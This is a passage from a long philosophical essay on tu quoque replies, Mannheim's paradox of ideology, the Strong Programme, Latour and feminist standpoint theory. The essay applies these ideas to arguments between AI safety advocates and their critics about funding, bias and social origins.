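Here the critic will surely continue to accept statistics and narrow the standard, perhaps by saying that eugenic ancestry matters only where eugenic assumptions still influence the work. That is a better standard, and close to the one Gebru and Torres use when they argue that the old attitudes survive in the movement to build AGI. A defender of AI safety then has to discuss whether those attitudes do survive, and can't answer by mentioning Galton again.

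### "You claimed an advantage over me that you lack"

1. You say that people should believe you and not me because you are independent of the industry.
2. You are not independent of the industry.
3. Therefore, your supposed independence is no reason to prefer your view to mine.

This is a fair reply whenever the second premise is true, and that premise is often the easiest to check because grants, jobs and shares leave records. An example is "You call yourself an independent academic, but your start-up sells AI models."

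Matthews explains why such replies are most effective against people who speak as experts. Experts who rely on their standing ask the audience to trust them, so the audience can reasonably ask whether they deserve it. Matthews describes an Australian television interview in which a marketing executive explained how effectively advertising changes people's behaviour, but later denied that it had any real link to the rise in teenage smoking. Viewers who had trusted his expertise could reasonably suspend that trust until he explained the inconsistency. An AI company would be in the same position if it told investors that its system would soon replace most office workers, but told legislators that the system was too weak to need regulation.

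But Matthews argues that the audience should refuse to accept the claim on the speaker's word only if the speaker also fails to explain the contradiction and there is no innocent explanation for that failure. In the notes, Matthews raises the possibility that the executive was lying. In that case he understood advertising, and viewers had learned that he was dishonest rather than incompetent.

The reply has no force against people who never claimed the advantage. Casado, the a16z partner, admitted his bias, so telling him that he isn't neutral adds nothing. The reply also fails if the fault is in a different area from the claim. William Bennett, an American politician known for his writing on virtue, turned out to be a heavy gambler, but Aikin doubts that this made him a hypocrite about honesty or courage. Similarly, a scholar with strong political opinions may still be independent of AI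 companies.

### When the reply derails a discussion

Even a true accusation can stop people from settling a disagreement. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2003), in *More about Fallacies as Derailments of Strategic Maneuvering*, treat argument as an attempt to resolve a disagreement by rules that both sides accept. People usually also want to win, and most of the time they can try to do so within the rules. In *Strategic Maneuvering* (2006), the same two scholars say that a discussion derails when the wish to win overrides the rules. Listeners often miss this because the bad move looks much like a legitimate one.

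Two people need some shared premises before they can argue usefully. If one person proposes a premise after earlier denying it, the other may refuse to start from it. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser consider this refusal sound only if both statements belong to the same discussion, which means that the disagreement, the rules, the other premises, and the speaker's position and role must all be the same. A newspaper article and a reader's letter about it a week later can count as one discussion.

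Torres wrote in 2022 that a superintelligence could cause human extinction, and in 2023 that leading figures who warned of extinction were not really concerned about actual people. A defender who answers the 2023 article with "You too believed in the danger" changes the subject from what those figures want to what a machine might do.

The rule suits premises that someone accepts only for the sake of argument, as a lawyer might. It could be too generous to writers who sincerely assert one thing in one magazine and the opposite in another, unless readers treat the two articles as parts of the same dispute. When someone contradicts an opinion they published as their own, readers can reasonably ask what changed their mind.

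Actions are harder to use in a "you too" reply than statements. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser hold that an action commits a person to a claim only if both sides agree that it does. A professor who takes a grant from Google has hardly agreed that Google's products are fair, so a critic can't treat the grant as a statement. The grant is still evidence of a possible bias, but bias is a different charge from contradiction.

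Rosiak-Zięba (2025), in *Argument „tu quoque” i zarzut hipokryzji na przykładzie debat prezydenckich w Polsce*, examined charges of hypocrisy in Poland's televised presidential debates of 2015 and 2020. She concluded that politicians can sometimes use the demand for consistency to manipulate. This is partly because vague standards for comparing actions let an accuser pair two that are only loosely alike. In a dispute about AI, someone can almost always find a company, donor or conference that connects an opponent with the people they criticise.

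### Why a good reply still doesn't rescue the belief

Suppose two drivers collide at a crossroads, and each tells the police that their own light was green. The second driver says the first would lie to avoid paying for the damage, and the first replies that the second has the same motive. The reply is fair, and the police should stop preferring the second driver's word. But they still don't know who had the green light, so they need independent evidence from a traffic camera or a bystander.

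If a safety advocate's funding is a good reason to discount their word, it is still a good reason when an ethics scholar has funders too. The scholar can no longer claim to be more trustworthy than the advocate, but this doesn't restore the support that the advocate's word gave to the belief that AI is dangerous.

One exception is an accusation that depends entirely on the accuser's word. If a former employee says that a charity invents its results, and the employee turns out to be a habitual liar, the results are as credible as they were before the accusation. Discrediting the accuser rarely helps when the accusation concerns grants and shareholdings, which other people can confirm.

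A defender can also argue that the critic's standard is false, perhaps because it would discredit the evidence that smoking causes cancer. If that argument succeeds, the objection fails against everyone. But this is a general argument about evidence, and it would be just as good if the critic had no funders or founders. It also restores only the support the belief had before the objection, which may not have been much.

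A safety advocate who defends a belief with a fallacious "you too" may still be right about AI, so critics don't refute the belief by pointing out the fallacy. *Tu Quoque?* gives the example of a person who says that lying is always wrong, but who once lied to a gunman about where his intended victim was. A listener who treats the lie as proof that the rule is wrong has reasoned badly, although the rule may well be wrong.

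A critic can also agree with the reply. The smoking father can tell his daughter that he shouldn't smoke either, and that he is warning her because he can't stop. Matthews mentions the actor Yul Brynner, who died of lung cancer in 1985 after recording an advertisement that urged people not to smoke. His smoking made the warning more convincing. A genealogical critic who says "Yes, my funders may influence me as well, so don't rely on either of us" gives up any claim to be more trustworthy than the safety advocate. But the critic can still ask for evidence that doesn't depend on trust, which the advocate can't provide by pointing to the critic's funders again.

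"You too" is weakest against a critic whose case rests on harm. The Kenyan workers who labelled abusive text for OpenAI's filters earned very little, regardless of who funds the critic. Even if the critic's own university also underpays its staff, the Kenyan workers were still underpaid.

Van Eemeren and Houtlosser report that in 1999, judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled that the "you too" argument does not apply to international humanitarian law, because each side must obey that law whether or not the other does. The judges did allow evidence of the other side's conduct if it helped to rebut an allegation or explain the accused's behaviour, provided that the defence first stated what the evidence was for. An AI company could similarly cite local wages to dispute a claim about how badly it paid people, but other employers' bad conduct would not excuse its own.

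Some duties depend on what the other side does. *Tu Quoque?* gives the example of a seller who fails to deliver and then complains that the buyer has not paid. The buyer can fairly point to the seller's breach. If two AI laboratories promised each other to pause training and one secretly kept training, it could hardly complain when the other resumed. But each laboratory would still owe the public the same care as before, since the public had broken no promise to either.

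## Does a theory of the social roots of all thought refute itself?

A safety advocate who answers a critic with "you too" usually has a particular grant or employer in mind. In *Ideologie und Utopie* (1929), the sociologist Karl Mannheim made the much broader claim that all thinking about society depends on the thinker's place in it. That would apply to every camp in the dispute about AI, but also to Mannheim. If a social origin is enough to discredit an idea, it discredits his theory too.

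Mannheim fled from Hungary to Germany in 1919. He wrote for a country where liberals, conservatives, socialists and fascists were explaining away each other's opinions. According to Social Theory Applied's *Knowledge and the Question of Objectivity* (2019), he hoped to stop politicians from calling their opponents ideologues while exempting themselves. More than 30 major papers appeared in reply before Hitler came to power. An English edition, *Ideology and Utopia*, followed in 1936.

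### Whom to suspect, and of what

Mannheim distinguished a particular from a total conception of ideology. The particular conception concerns single assertions. Suppose a factory owner says a river is clean, and a neighbour suspects he says so because cleaning it would cost him money. The owner may be lying or deceiving himself, but he and the neighbour still agree on what evidence would settle the matter, such as a water sample.

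The total conception concerns an opponent's whole way of thinking, including their concepts. Suppose the neighbour says instead that people of the owner's class can think of a river only as a resource with a price. A water sample won't settle this, because the two disagree about what counts as damage. To explain total ideologies, Mannheim appealed to a "correspondence" between a group's situation and its perspective rather than to self-interest. He never made clear what the correspondence consists of.

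Critics of AI safety use both conceptions. When the AI Now Institute argues that companies talk about AGI for profit, it casts doubt on particular statements. Gebru and Torres come closer to the total conception, because they describe shared assumptions about intelligence, progress and the future. But a total ideology is a scholar's reconstruction. *Précis of Mannheim's Ideology and Utopia*, by CTWG, a group that studies critical theory, explains that any actual person holds only fragments of it. So even if the TESCREAL bundle is a real worldview, Brennan is right that individual members may not hold all of it.

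Mannheim also distinguished a special form of the total conception, in which an analyst examines only the opponent's thought, from a general form, in which the analyst examines everyone's, "including his own".

People who suspect whole ways of thinking, including their own, run into trouble because they also have to suspect the methods they would use to check it. If they suspected only single statements, they could check their own statements one at a time, by methods they trust.

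### From one party's weapon to everyone's

Mannheim begins his history of this suspicion with ordinary distrust. After the Florentines drove out the Medici in 1494, some citizens took office and changed their minds about public affairs. People said that these men had one mind in the square and another in the palace. Machiavelli, who recorded the saying, thought the officials had changed their minds because they had learned more about the facts, but the crowd blamed corruption. Mannheim saw the saying as an early form of the habit of tracing opinions to interests. The story also shows how this habit can mislead, because taking office may change what people know as well as what they want.

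The word "ideology" came later. It first referred to a French school of philosophers who wanted to base the study of culture on psychology and anthropology. Napoleon turned it into an insult for people whose doctrines were useless in practice.

The total conception depended on ideas from philosophy. Immanuel Kant argued that the mind organises experience and does not simply receive it. G. W. F. Hegel added that forms of thought change through history, and Marxists then tied these forms to social classes. A Marxist could then attribute a factory owner's entire outlook to his class and dismiss his economics without answering each argument.

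But the method can be applied to anyone, not just factory owners. Max Weber, the German sociologist, remarked that the materialist interpretation of history is not a cab that people can get in and out of as they please, and that even revolutionaries can't make it stop to let them out. Other scholars began to ask which social position had produced Marxism, and soon every party was using the method on the others.

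Hunot's *Ideology Before Walsby, Some Notes on Karl Mannheim’s Work on Ideology* quotes Mannheim's complaint that socialists and communists still regarded their own thought as "entirely free of any taint of ideology". Marxists could reply that they had always called their doctrine the outlook of the working class, and that this outlook was also scientific. But then a view can have a social origin and still be true, so they can't dismiss an economist's view just because of its social origin.

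The dispute about AI has followed the same course. Critics traced AI safety to eugenics, a defender traced the critique to the Jesuits, and investors and nonprofits have accused each other of wanting money or power.

### The paradox in five steps

1. Every belief that people hold about society results from their social position.
2. If a belief results from social position, it is invalid.
3. Therefore, every belief about society is invalid.
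4. Statement 1 is a belief about society.
5. Therefore, statement 1 is invalid.

Here, "invalid" means that nobody has good reason to hold the belief. The argument shows that someone who accepts both premises loses the reason to accept the first. This makes the theory self-undermining, but it doesn't show that statement 1 is false.

Mannheim did limit his theory. E-IR's *Karl Mannheim’s Sociology of Political Knowledge* opens with a line in which he contrasts the "exact" sciences with political knowledge, which he says cannot be separated from "interest and motivation". This limit could exempt some claims about how neural networks behave, but not Mannheim's own theory, which is about society.

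The theory undermines itself only if we accept the second premise, that socially caused beliefs are invalid. Without that premise, theorists can apply the theory to themselves safely. Mannheim's exile, for example, may have helped him notice that people in different places take different things for granted. That would be a social cause of his theory, and also a reason to think he had seen something real. The Marxist philosopher Max Horkheimer (1930) raised this objection in his review *A New Concept of Ideology?*, asking, "Why is the insight not just as situationally determined as the error?"

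The damaging premise looks plausible because social position sometimes does produce a belief whether or not the belief is true. Such a process is off-track and gives good reason to doubt the belief. But a scholar has to show this case by case, and a finding that most conservatives own land doesn't show it. If someone did show it for all beliefs about society, there would be good reason to doubt the theory too, a kind of self-defeat that analytic philosophers have since studied closely. The milder premise that a social cause is some reason to check a belief is much safer, because a theorist can check the theory too.

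Mannheim may not have accepted the damaging premise. He described how unmaskers undermine a theory by showing that it is "merely a function of the generally prevailing social situation". But in *Karl Mannheim and the Sociology of Knowledge*, Kettler and Meja read him as denying that a belief's origin alone can settle its validity, and say he thought ideologies were one-sided but could still produce knowledge. He was probably describing unmasking as the parties practiced it, and then trying to build a version without the premise. He did not always keep the two separate. Alexander von Schelting, an influential reviewer of the English edition, accused him of confusing what ideas mean with whether they are valid.

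The philosopher Hannah Arendt attacked the first premise instead. In a 1930 review, she objected that Mannheim treated thought as always secondary to social and economic life. She drew on Weber's study of Protestantism, in which a religious idea of work as a calling came before capitalism and helped bring it about. She thought economic position dominates people's thinking only under certain historical conditions, and that Mannheim had mistaken the conditions of his own time for a general law.

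Her example shows that ideas can shape society, but not that some ideas have no social causes, since Weber's Protestants had a social position too. But she was right that the amount of social influence varies, so a sociologist has to find out how much a group's position affects a given belief.

### What Geertz added

The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz gave "Mannheim's Paradox" its name in his 1964 essay *Ideology as a Cultural System*. He compared it to Zeno's puzzle in which Achilles can never catch a tortoise that has a head start. Mannheim's paradox raised doubts about whether sociology can be objective, as Zeno's had about mathematical reasoning.

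Geertz wanted to know whether "ideology" could still be a scientific term once it had become an accusation. He quoted a joke about how people use it: "I have a social philosophy; you have political opinions; he has an ideology." Scholars used the word pejoratively too. *The American Business Creed* assured readers that nobody should mind having their views called ideology, and then listed ideology's main characteristics as bias, oversimplification, emotive language and adaptation to public prejudice.

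Mannheim thought that groups with competing systems of thought "hardly live in the same world of thought", and he asked how human beings could "still think and live at all" once they had fully pursued the suspicion that all thought has social roots. In 1940, he wrote that explaining ideas by their social background may lead to "complete despair" and might discourage people from thinking about urgent problems.

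Geertz was concerned about the standing of a science, and Mannheim about whether people who deeply distrust each other can think and act together. Solving the first problem might not solve the second, because sociologists could prove that their methods were sound and the parties they studied might still refuse to believe each other.

Geertz blamed the paradox partly on crude theories of ideology. Scholars explained ideologies either by interest, as masks and weapons in a struggle for power, or by strain, as a way of relieving anxiety. He thought the interest theory took too simple a view of psychology. Its supporters could make a specific but implausible claim, such as that soldiers care about domestic policy mainly as a way to enlarge the army, or a safe but nearly empty one, such as that soldiers' ideas "reflect" their position. The claim that AI safety reflects the interests of Silicon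 Valley is also nearly empty until someone specifies whose interests affected which belief, and how.

His own remedy was to study what ideological statements mean before explaining why people make them. American unions, for example, called the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 a "slave labor law". A scholar who takes the phrase literally will find it false and look for the bias behind it, but as a metaphor it expresses a judgement about the law that others can dispute. This advice is useful for reading Andreessen on cults, but less so for assessing the claim that AI could kill everyone, which its main defenders mean literally.

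### Does general suspicion protect the powerful?

Mannheim's theory avoids refuting itself if it drops the inference from "socially caused" to "invalid", but calling something an ideology then becomes a much weaker criticism. Horkheimer thought this suited the people in charge. He quoted a speech that Machiavelli wrote for the leader of a revolt by the Florentine poor, in which the rebel says that the rich got their wealth by fraud or force and then hid this by calling it earnings. The rebel is exposing a specific excuse that protects specific people. If his complaint also counts as ideology, the word no longer distinguishes it from the excuse.

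In his review, published as the Depression was beginning, Horkheimer also objected that "no real misery appears" in Mannheim's description of the crisis of the age. His colleague Theodor Adorno later complained that Mannheim called everything into question but criticised nothing.

The theory doesn't imply that all perspectives are equally valid, but there is a real danger that people will use it as if it did. An AI company and its data workers can have different perspectives on pay while only one of them is right, and wage records can show which. But when a journalist writes that the company has one perspective and the workers have another, readers may conclude that both are equally valid.

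Horkheimer's position needs the same kind of support. He thought Marx's analysis of class was correct, and he was entitled to argue for it from the evidence. But Mannheim was right that Marxists have a class position too, so Horkheimer could not establish the analysis by pointing out the class position of everyone who disagreed.

In 1941, the American sociologist Robert K. Merton credited Mannheim with clarifying how knowledge depends on social structure, but wanted his findings "shorn of their epistemological impedimenta", meaning without the claims about truth and validity. Kettler and Meja report that Merton thought Mannheim's arguments about the social sciences implied only what Weber had already said, that values affect which problems researchers choose. On this view, social position may explain why one scholar studies data workers in Kenya and another studies extinction, but it doesn't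 show whether either has the facts right.

This removes the paradox, and most American sociologists accepted something like it. But it may understate the effect of social position, because the choice of topics can mislead people even when no one makes a mistake. Geertz cites the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who distinguished false statements from true ones that give an unbalanced account. If every researcher in a field studied the same danger, their papers could all be correct and still leave readers with a wrong idea of which dangers matter most.

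### Relationism

Mannheim rejected the label "relativist" and called his position relationism. He thought relativists were right that historical thinking depends on the thinker's position, but that they had kept an old ideal of knowledge modeled on "two times two is four", a statement that carries no trace of who made it. Anyone who expects political knowledge to be like that will be disappointed, and may decide that all political opinions are equally arbitrary. Relationists give up this ideal and hold that, as CTWG put it, knowledge shaped by history is still knowledge. They think statements about society get their meaning from their relations to each other within a framework of thought, and that the framework belongs to a social situation.

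Motion is a helpful comparison. A train passenger says the cup on her table is at rest, and a man on the platform says it is moving at 100 kilometres an hour. Each statement is correct relative to the speaker, but either speaker could have made a mistake. Near the end of his life, Mannheim wrote that we observe the world "from a moving staircase".

The comparison works because physicists can convert one observer's measurements into the other's. Seidel (2011), in *Relativism or Relationism?*, finds two kinds of objectivity in Mannheim's work, one within a style of thought and one between styles. The first is easy to understand, since liberals can catch each other's errors by liberal standards, but most relativists would accept it too. Mannheim needs the second kind to differ from them. However, he had no formula for converting a liberal's account of a strike into a socialist's. Faragó (2002),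 in *Relativism in the Sociology of Knowledge*, notes that some critics saw no real difference between relationism and relativism, and they are right unless there is some way to compare frameworks.

Mannheim also replied to those who called him a relativist that their charge came from one particular theory of knowledge, which belonged to a passing historical period. This is a poor "you too" reply, because the critic's standard may have a history and still be correct. To conclude from its history that the standard fails, Mannheim would have to assume that a view's historical origins discredit it, and that assumption would discredit his own theory too.

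He did propose comparing ideas by whether they fit the reality of their time. His example was a landowner whose estate has become a capitalist business but who still thinks of himself as a father to his labourers. The landowner's ideas are out of date, so he misunderstands what he is doing.

The example is convincing, but Horkheimer saw that Mannheim can call the landowner mistaken only if the estate really is a capitalist business. Mannheim treats that as a fact established by observation, not as one more perspective. Defending it on the grounds that it suits the times would be circular, because he uses the same description of the estate to decide what suits the times.

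### Putting the partial views together

Mannheim thought that the adherents of each main ideology had seen something the others had missed. Kettler and Meja say he linked liberalism to the rising middle class, conservatism to the classes that lost out as it rose, and socialism to industrial workers. He thought a scholar could combine what was valid in each outlook by relating them to each other and to their circumstances. He expected this to give "the broadest possible extension of our horizon of vision", not a final truth.

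He observed, for instance, that conservative officials tend to turn political problems into administrative ones. An official may see at once that a new tax will be impossible to collect, but mistake a revolt against it for an administrative failure. A good synthesis would keep the official's judgement about collecting the tax and correct the misreading of the revolt.

Views are easiest to combine when they concern different things. An AI ethics scholar may be right about how companies treat data workers while a safety advocate is right about how a model behaves in tests. But Mannheim thought groups experience the same facts differently, so nobody can simply add their accounts together.

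Sometimes the accounts also contradict each other. If a sceptic says that AI will never be able to cause a catastrophe and a safety advocate says that it might be able to within ten years, no broader perspective can make both of them right. Settling on fifty years wouldn't be a synthesis either, because neither side has given any reason to believe that figure. Somebody has to examine the arguments and reject at least one of the two claims. Looking for what each group has noticed is a sensible start, but it doesn't provide a rule for deciding who is right.

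Horkheimer questioned whether conflicting outlooks had to fit together at all. Mannheim wrote as though they were parts of one whole, and as though history had a meaning that people were gradually uncovering. By his own theory, that belief is the product of a particular situation and deserves no special trust. The objection is strong against a synthesis of all outlooks but much weaker against a modest one, since a judge can combine the testimony of two witnesses without believing that history has a purpose.

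### Who is detached enough to do it?

Mannheim assigned the work to what he called the "socially unattached intelligentsia", a phrase he took from the sociologist Alfred Weber, Max's brother. These were educated people who did not belong firmly to any one class. Moebius (2025) explains that, in Mannheim's view, education made them better able to recognise their own social ties and to loosen them. Their sensitivity and capacity for distance also opened them to other people's standpoints. (Standpoint theorists, who came much later, look for the advantage among the disadvantaged instead.)

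Mannheim called intellectuals only relatively unattached, so the fact that professors have salaries doesn't refute him. But salaries and careers are still attachments, and a degree doesn't guarantee that people will question their own side. They may use their education to defend it more cleverly. Casado's hope that academics would advise policymakers on AI has the same problem, as Fei-Fei Li's position at World Labs showed.

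The idea is also somewhat circular. Mannheim needs intellectuals to judge which parts of each ideology are valid, but the claim that they can do this comes from an intellectual. Merton compared this kind of escape from relativism to Baron Munchausen pulling himself out of a swamp by his own whiskers.

Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, devoted a chapter of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) to the sociology of knowledge. He noted how easily its method applies to its own practitioners, and added that the people most convinced they have shed their prejudices are often the most prejudiced. His more important objection was that Mannheim had looked for objectivity in the wrong place. Popper thought that scientists were as partial as anyone else, and that science is objective, to the extent that it is, because they publish their work and others try to find mistakes in it.

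Popper imagined Robinson Crusoe building laboratories on his island and writing papers that agree exactly with the results of real scientists. He denied that this would be science in the full sense, since nobody but Crusoe could check the results or correct his prejudices. He also pointed out that Albert Einstein exposed physicists' false assumptions about time by working on problems in physics, not by examining physicists' social backgrounds.

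This is a better answer than relying on a detached class of people, because it works even if every participant is biased. A safety advocate and an industry optimist can test the same model and publish the results. It works less well for forecasts that nobody can test before the event, although critics can still examine the reasoning behind them and any nearer-term predictions they imply.

Popper's method also needs critics who don't all share the same prejudice. If everyone able to check a result comes from the same few companies, they may never question the assumptions they share. Mannheim's sociology can still help people work out which critics are missing. Sociologists in the later Strong Programme applied the same kind of inquiry to science itself, including the theories they thought were true.

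### Breiner's harder paradox

The political theorist Peter Breiner thinks the familiar paradox is only a preliminary to a more persistent one. Suppose everyone agrees that an idea's social origin doesn't make it invalid. A political scientist can then compare an ideology with political reality, as Mannheim did with the landowner. But the scientist first has to describe that reality, and the description will draw on the same ideologies, or on a partisan understanding of them.

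To explain fear of AI by the conditions of life in Silicon Valley, a sociologist has to say what those conditions are. Many safety advocates would describe a race to build something its makers can't control. An ethics scholar might describe a few companies gaining power over everyone else. A sceptic might describe a financial bubble, and an industry optimist might describe the most productive place on earth. Each description makes a different belief look realistic and the others look like products of their surroundings. The sociologist can't test the four beliefs against a neutral set of facts about Silicon Valley, because the camps disagree partly about which facts are central.

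According to Breiner, Mannheim's response was a new political science that drew on Marx and Weber. Scholars would compare the competing ideologies of a period and use the insights of each to identify gaps in the others. Comparing a liberal's account with a socialist's, for example, may show that the socialist has ignored the police and the liberal has ignored the landlord. The scholars would then form a provisional synthesis, which they would have to revise when the situation changed.

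This response makes a one-sided description harder to maintain, but it doesn't remove the problem, since scholars still have to choose which ideologies to include and decide when one has exposed a real gap in another. The problem is less severe for single facts than for accounts of a whole society. People in all four camps can agree that California's legislature passed SB 1047 and that Newsom vetoed it. They disagree about whether the veto saved an industry from its enemies or did nothing to protect the public, and counting votes can't settle that.

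## Can a critic admit a social position and still claim to see more clearly?

Later scholars who studied the social roots of knowledge mostly accepted that their own views had such roots too. A group of sociologists in Edinburgh in the 1970s decided that this didn't undermine their views, because having a social cause doesn't count against a belief. Feminist philosophers wanted to go on criticising biased science, so they argued that everyone has a social position and that some positions are better than others for finding things out. A critic of AI safety could take either view, but anyone who follows the Edinburgh sociologists has to stop debunking beliefs by pointing to their social origins.

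### The Strong Programme

David Bloor set out the Edinburgh approach in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976) and called it the Strong Programme. Sociologists had tended to look for social causes behind scientists' mistakes and to assume that true theories needed no such explanation. Bloor wanted them to explain both. The encyclopedia article *Strong programme* lists his four requirements:

- **Causality:** sociologists look for the psychological, social and cultural conditions that bring about claims to knowledge.
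- **Impartiality:** they study successful claims as well as unsuccessful ones.
- **Symmetry:** they use the same types of explanation for both.
- **Reflexivity:** their explanations must apply to sociology itself.

Symmetry is stricter than impartiality. An impartial historian could explain everyone's beliefs and still say that astronomers accepted the right theory because of the evidence and the wrong one because of the Church. Symmetry requires the historian to use the same kinds of causes to explain both. If training and rivalry help explain why physicists accepted a theory that later failed, sociologists should check whether they also help explain why physicists accepted the theories that lasted.

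Opponents said that the programme refuted itself, since Bloor's own theory must also have social causes. Bloor replied, much as Horkheimer had argued against Mannheim, that a belief with a social cause need not be mistaken, so sociologists can study themselves without discrediting their work. He did this briefly in an interview with Briatte (2007), recalling that David Edge, who made the appointments in Edinburgh, had trained as a radio astronomer and probably chose people who shared his scientific outlook. Edge's preferences help explain why the group looked for causes when other scholars were interpreting meanings, but they don't show that looking for causes was a mistake.

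But this reply also implies that finding a belief's social cause doesn't discredit it, since true beliefs have social causes too. Suppose a sociologist studies a reading group in Berkeley whose members have come to fear AI. She finds that they learned the fear from friends, and that it earned them respect and sometimes a job. Symmetry requires her to look for similar causes among people who dismiss the danger. She may explain both beliefs well without giving anyone a reason to prefer either. Gebru and Torres's history could be part of such a study, but it would no longer count against AI safety.

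She might also discover that the group ignored every experiment that went against it. That would be damaging, but the fault would be disregarding evidence, which people from any background can do. To make this criticism, she would have to judge the experiments herself, and the programme asks sociologists to leave such judgements out of their explanations.

Critics of the programme also pointed out that good reasons can cause beliefs. One pupil says that seven times eight is 56 because she worked it out, and another says 54 because he guessed. It seems odd to explain both answers the same way. A defender of Bloor can reply that the first pupil learned arithmetic from a teacher, which is a social cause of a correct answer. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the teacher's method gives correct answers and guessing usually doesn't, which is what a debunker needs to know about a method.

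### How far should reflexivity go?

Some sociologists of science thought Bloor had demanded reflexivity and then neglected it. Xiao Ying (2004), in *反身性与“曼海姆悖论”* ("Reflexivity and Mannheim's Paradox"), reports Steve Woolgar's complaint that supporters of the Strong Programme felt free to set reflexivity aside in their research. When Malcolm Ashmore tried to study that research by its own rules, Bloor and others objected. Scientists who disliked the programme could then answer "tu quoque" ("you too").

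Woolgar and Ashmore divided the study of science into three stages. At first, scholars trusted both scientists' findings and their own methods. Later they treated scientists' findings as social constructions but still trusted their own. Woolgar and Ashmore wanted a third stage, in which scholars would treat their own accounts as constructions too.

Michael Mulkay argued that whether one experiment repeats another depends on how people interpret their similarities. He then admitted that his own analysis also relied on interpreting similarities, so readers had no very strong reason to accept it.

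Woolgar wanted scholars to question their own accounts indefinitely. But if a paper about physicists needs a second paper on how its author constructed the first, the second needs a third. Bruno Latour, who had written *Laboratory Life* with Woolgar, objected that the later papers would be no more reflexive than the earlier ones, because each would be just another account. He also thought writers should worry less about readers believing them too much and more about readers not believing them at all.

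Harry Collins wanted to stop much earlier. He proposed that sociologists treat the social world as real and their data about it as sound, while treating the natural world as a construction. In *Epistemological Chicken*, Collins and Yearley (1992) compared their colleagues to children who run across a road in front of cars, each trying to be the last to cross, because each new theorist had tried to doubt more than the one before. They thought that sociologists should stop competing and get on with their research.

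Collins described his own research as relativist. The paper *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* suggests that "sociological foundationalist" would be a better name, since he treated social facts as a secure basis for studying everything else. This is sensible as a working rule, because nobody can doubt everything, and a sociologist who interviews physicists has to trust some of her notes. But the rule doesn't show that facts about physicists are any more secure than facts about physics. The same goes for a critic who treats AI forecasts as products of Silicon Valley but her own description of Silicon Valley as plain fact, which is Breiner's problem again.

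Xiao concludes that relativist sociologists can't escape the paradox as long as they argue by rational standards. That seems right about anyone who says all accounts are equally unfounded and then asks readers to accept their own. It is less convincing against Bloor, who only needs to claim that a belief can have a social cause and still be right.

The quarrel left some bitterness. In an interview more than 25 years later, *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018), Collins blamed what he saw as the field's intellectual decline on the popularity of actor-network theory, an approach Latour had helped to create.

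### Latour and the climate strategist

By then Latour had his own worries about the field. *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?* (Latour, 2004) begins with the Republican strategist Frank Luntz, who acknowledged that the scientific debate on global warming was closing against his side but advised Republicans to "continue to make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". Latour had spent years pointing out the uncertainty in how scientists establish facts, and he asked whether he had been wrong to help found science studies.

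Latour had a similar experience in the French village where he lived. A neighbour thought him naive for believing that terrorists had attacked the United States in 2001, since in the neighbour's view everyone knew that the CIA and Mossad had done it. Latour was uncomfortable that conspiracy theorists, like some critics in his own profession, start by disbelieving what people say and then explain it by powerful hidden forces. He thought they had distorted scholars' arguments, but wrote that "these are our weapons nonetheless".

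Latour shows that Luntz and the neighbour argue like sociologists, but he gives no evidence that they learned to do so from sociologists. Cigarette makers were spreading doubt about cancer research long before Bloor's book, so people who want to deny good science don't seem to need help from science studies. His worry is more persuasive as a warning that scholars who have taught students to distrust every fact as a construction will struggle to explain why those students should trust climate scientists.

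Without recanting, he said critics should have been getting closer to the facts all along, and that their mistake was to turn away from the facts and study only the conditions that made them possible.

The most useful part of the essay is his account of how critics avoid noticing the problem. Critics explain things they don't believe in, such as a religion, as projections of people's wishes. They explain those people's behaviour by something they do believe in, such as economics or social class. They treat the things they love as simply real. Because they use a different method for each kind of object, they never have to face the contradiction.

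A critic of AI safety can easily apply genealogy selectively. She might explain belief in superintelligence as a projection of religious longing, and explain that longing by money and class, but treat the suffering of data workers as real. A safety advocate does the same if he attributes every sceptic's doubts to self-interest but treats his own forecasts as plain readings of the evidence. Either may be right, but they owe readers a reason for the different treatment. The critic has a fairly good one, since data workers' wages are on record and human extinction is only a forecast. But that reason concerns evidence, and she could give it without any genealogy.

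### Seeing from somewhere

The biologist and feminist theorist Donna Haraway expressed a similar unease 16 years before Latour. She and others had wanted a strong tool against the claims of a science they found hostile. In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) complained that treating science as mere rhetoric had given them one more excuse for not learning physics: "They're just texts anyway, so let the boys have them back." She wanted feminists to offer a better account of the world, which they could hardly do if every account was only a move in a struggle for power.

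Haraway answered that all knowledge is situated, meaning that people always know things from some particular place. She compared knowledge with eyesight. A dog sees few colours but smells things its owner never notices. Technicians turn a space probe's signals into a colour photograph of Jupiter, which may be accurate but still depends on the instruments and on the people who processed the signals. Haraway called the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere "the god trick". She thought that people who admit where they are looking from can be answerable for what they report.

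The philosopher Sandra Harding developed this into a method. In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993), she argued that ordinary scientific objectivity is too weak. Colleagues who don't share a researcher's prejudice may catch the error it causes, but if they all share it, scientific method gives them no systematic way to notice, and they depend on luck. Popper's reliance on mutual criticism has the same problem.

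Harding's remedy, strong objectivity, requires researchers to examine their own social position as part of their method, and to start their questions from the lives of marginalised people. She borrows an example from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Women have traditionally cooked, cleaned and looked after children and the sick, which left men free for abstract work. The better the women did this, the less the men noticed that it was work. A researcher who starts from such a woman's day will ask who assigned her these jobs and what the arrangement does for the economy, questions that may never occur to a researcher who starts from her husband's day.

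Standpoint theory holds that some social positions, especially those of the disadvantaged, can give better knowledge of some matters. The theory grew out of a similar claim that Marxists made for the working class. Harding thinks that marginalised people's lives are a source of good questions, though the answers may lie elsewhere, for example in the decisions of officials. Readers often take the theory to mean that the oppressed are always right, but she doesn't claim this. Anyone can start from these questions, including people who are not marginalised, and doing so doesn't guarantee an objective result. Harding does think it is necessary for one, which seems too strong, since by her own account researchers sometimes uncover a shared prejudice by luck.

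Harding was aware of the danger that troubled Latour. In *The myth of pure science*, a later defence for general readers, she acknowledged that it could seem dangerous to question objectivity amid constant "science-bashing" by governments. But she wanted stricter standards for science, whereas Luntz wanted voters to think that scientists had not settled the matter.

### The bias paradox

In 1993 the philosopher Louise Antony identified a difficulty that she called the bias paradox. Feminists had criticised scientists for male bias. But if every view is partial, why is partiality a fault in one's opponents? Engqvist (2020), in *The Bias Paradox*, sets out the problem in steps, one version of which runs roughly as follows:

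1. All knowledge is situated.
2. Some standpoints are less partial and less distorted than others.
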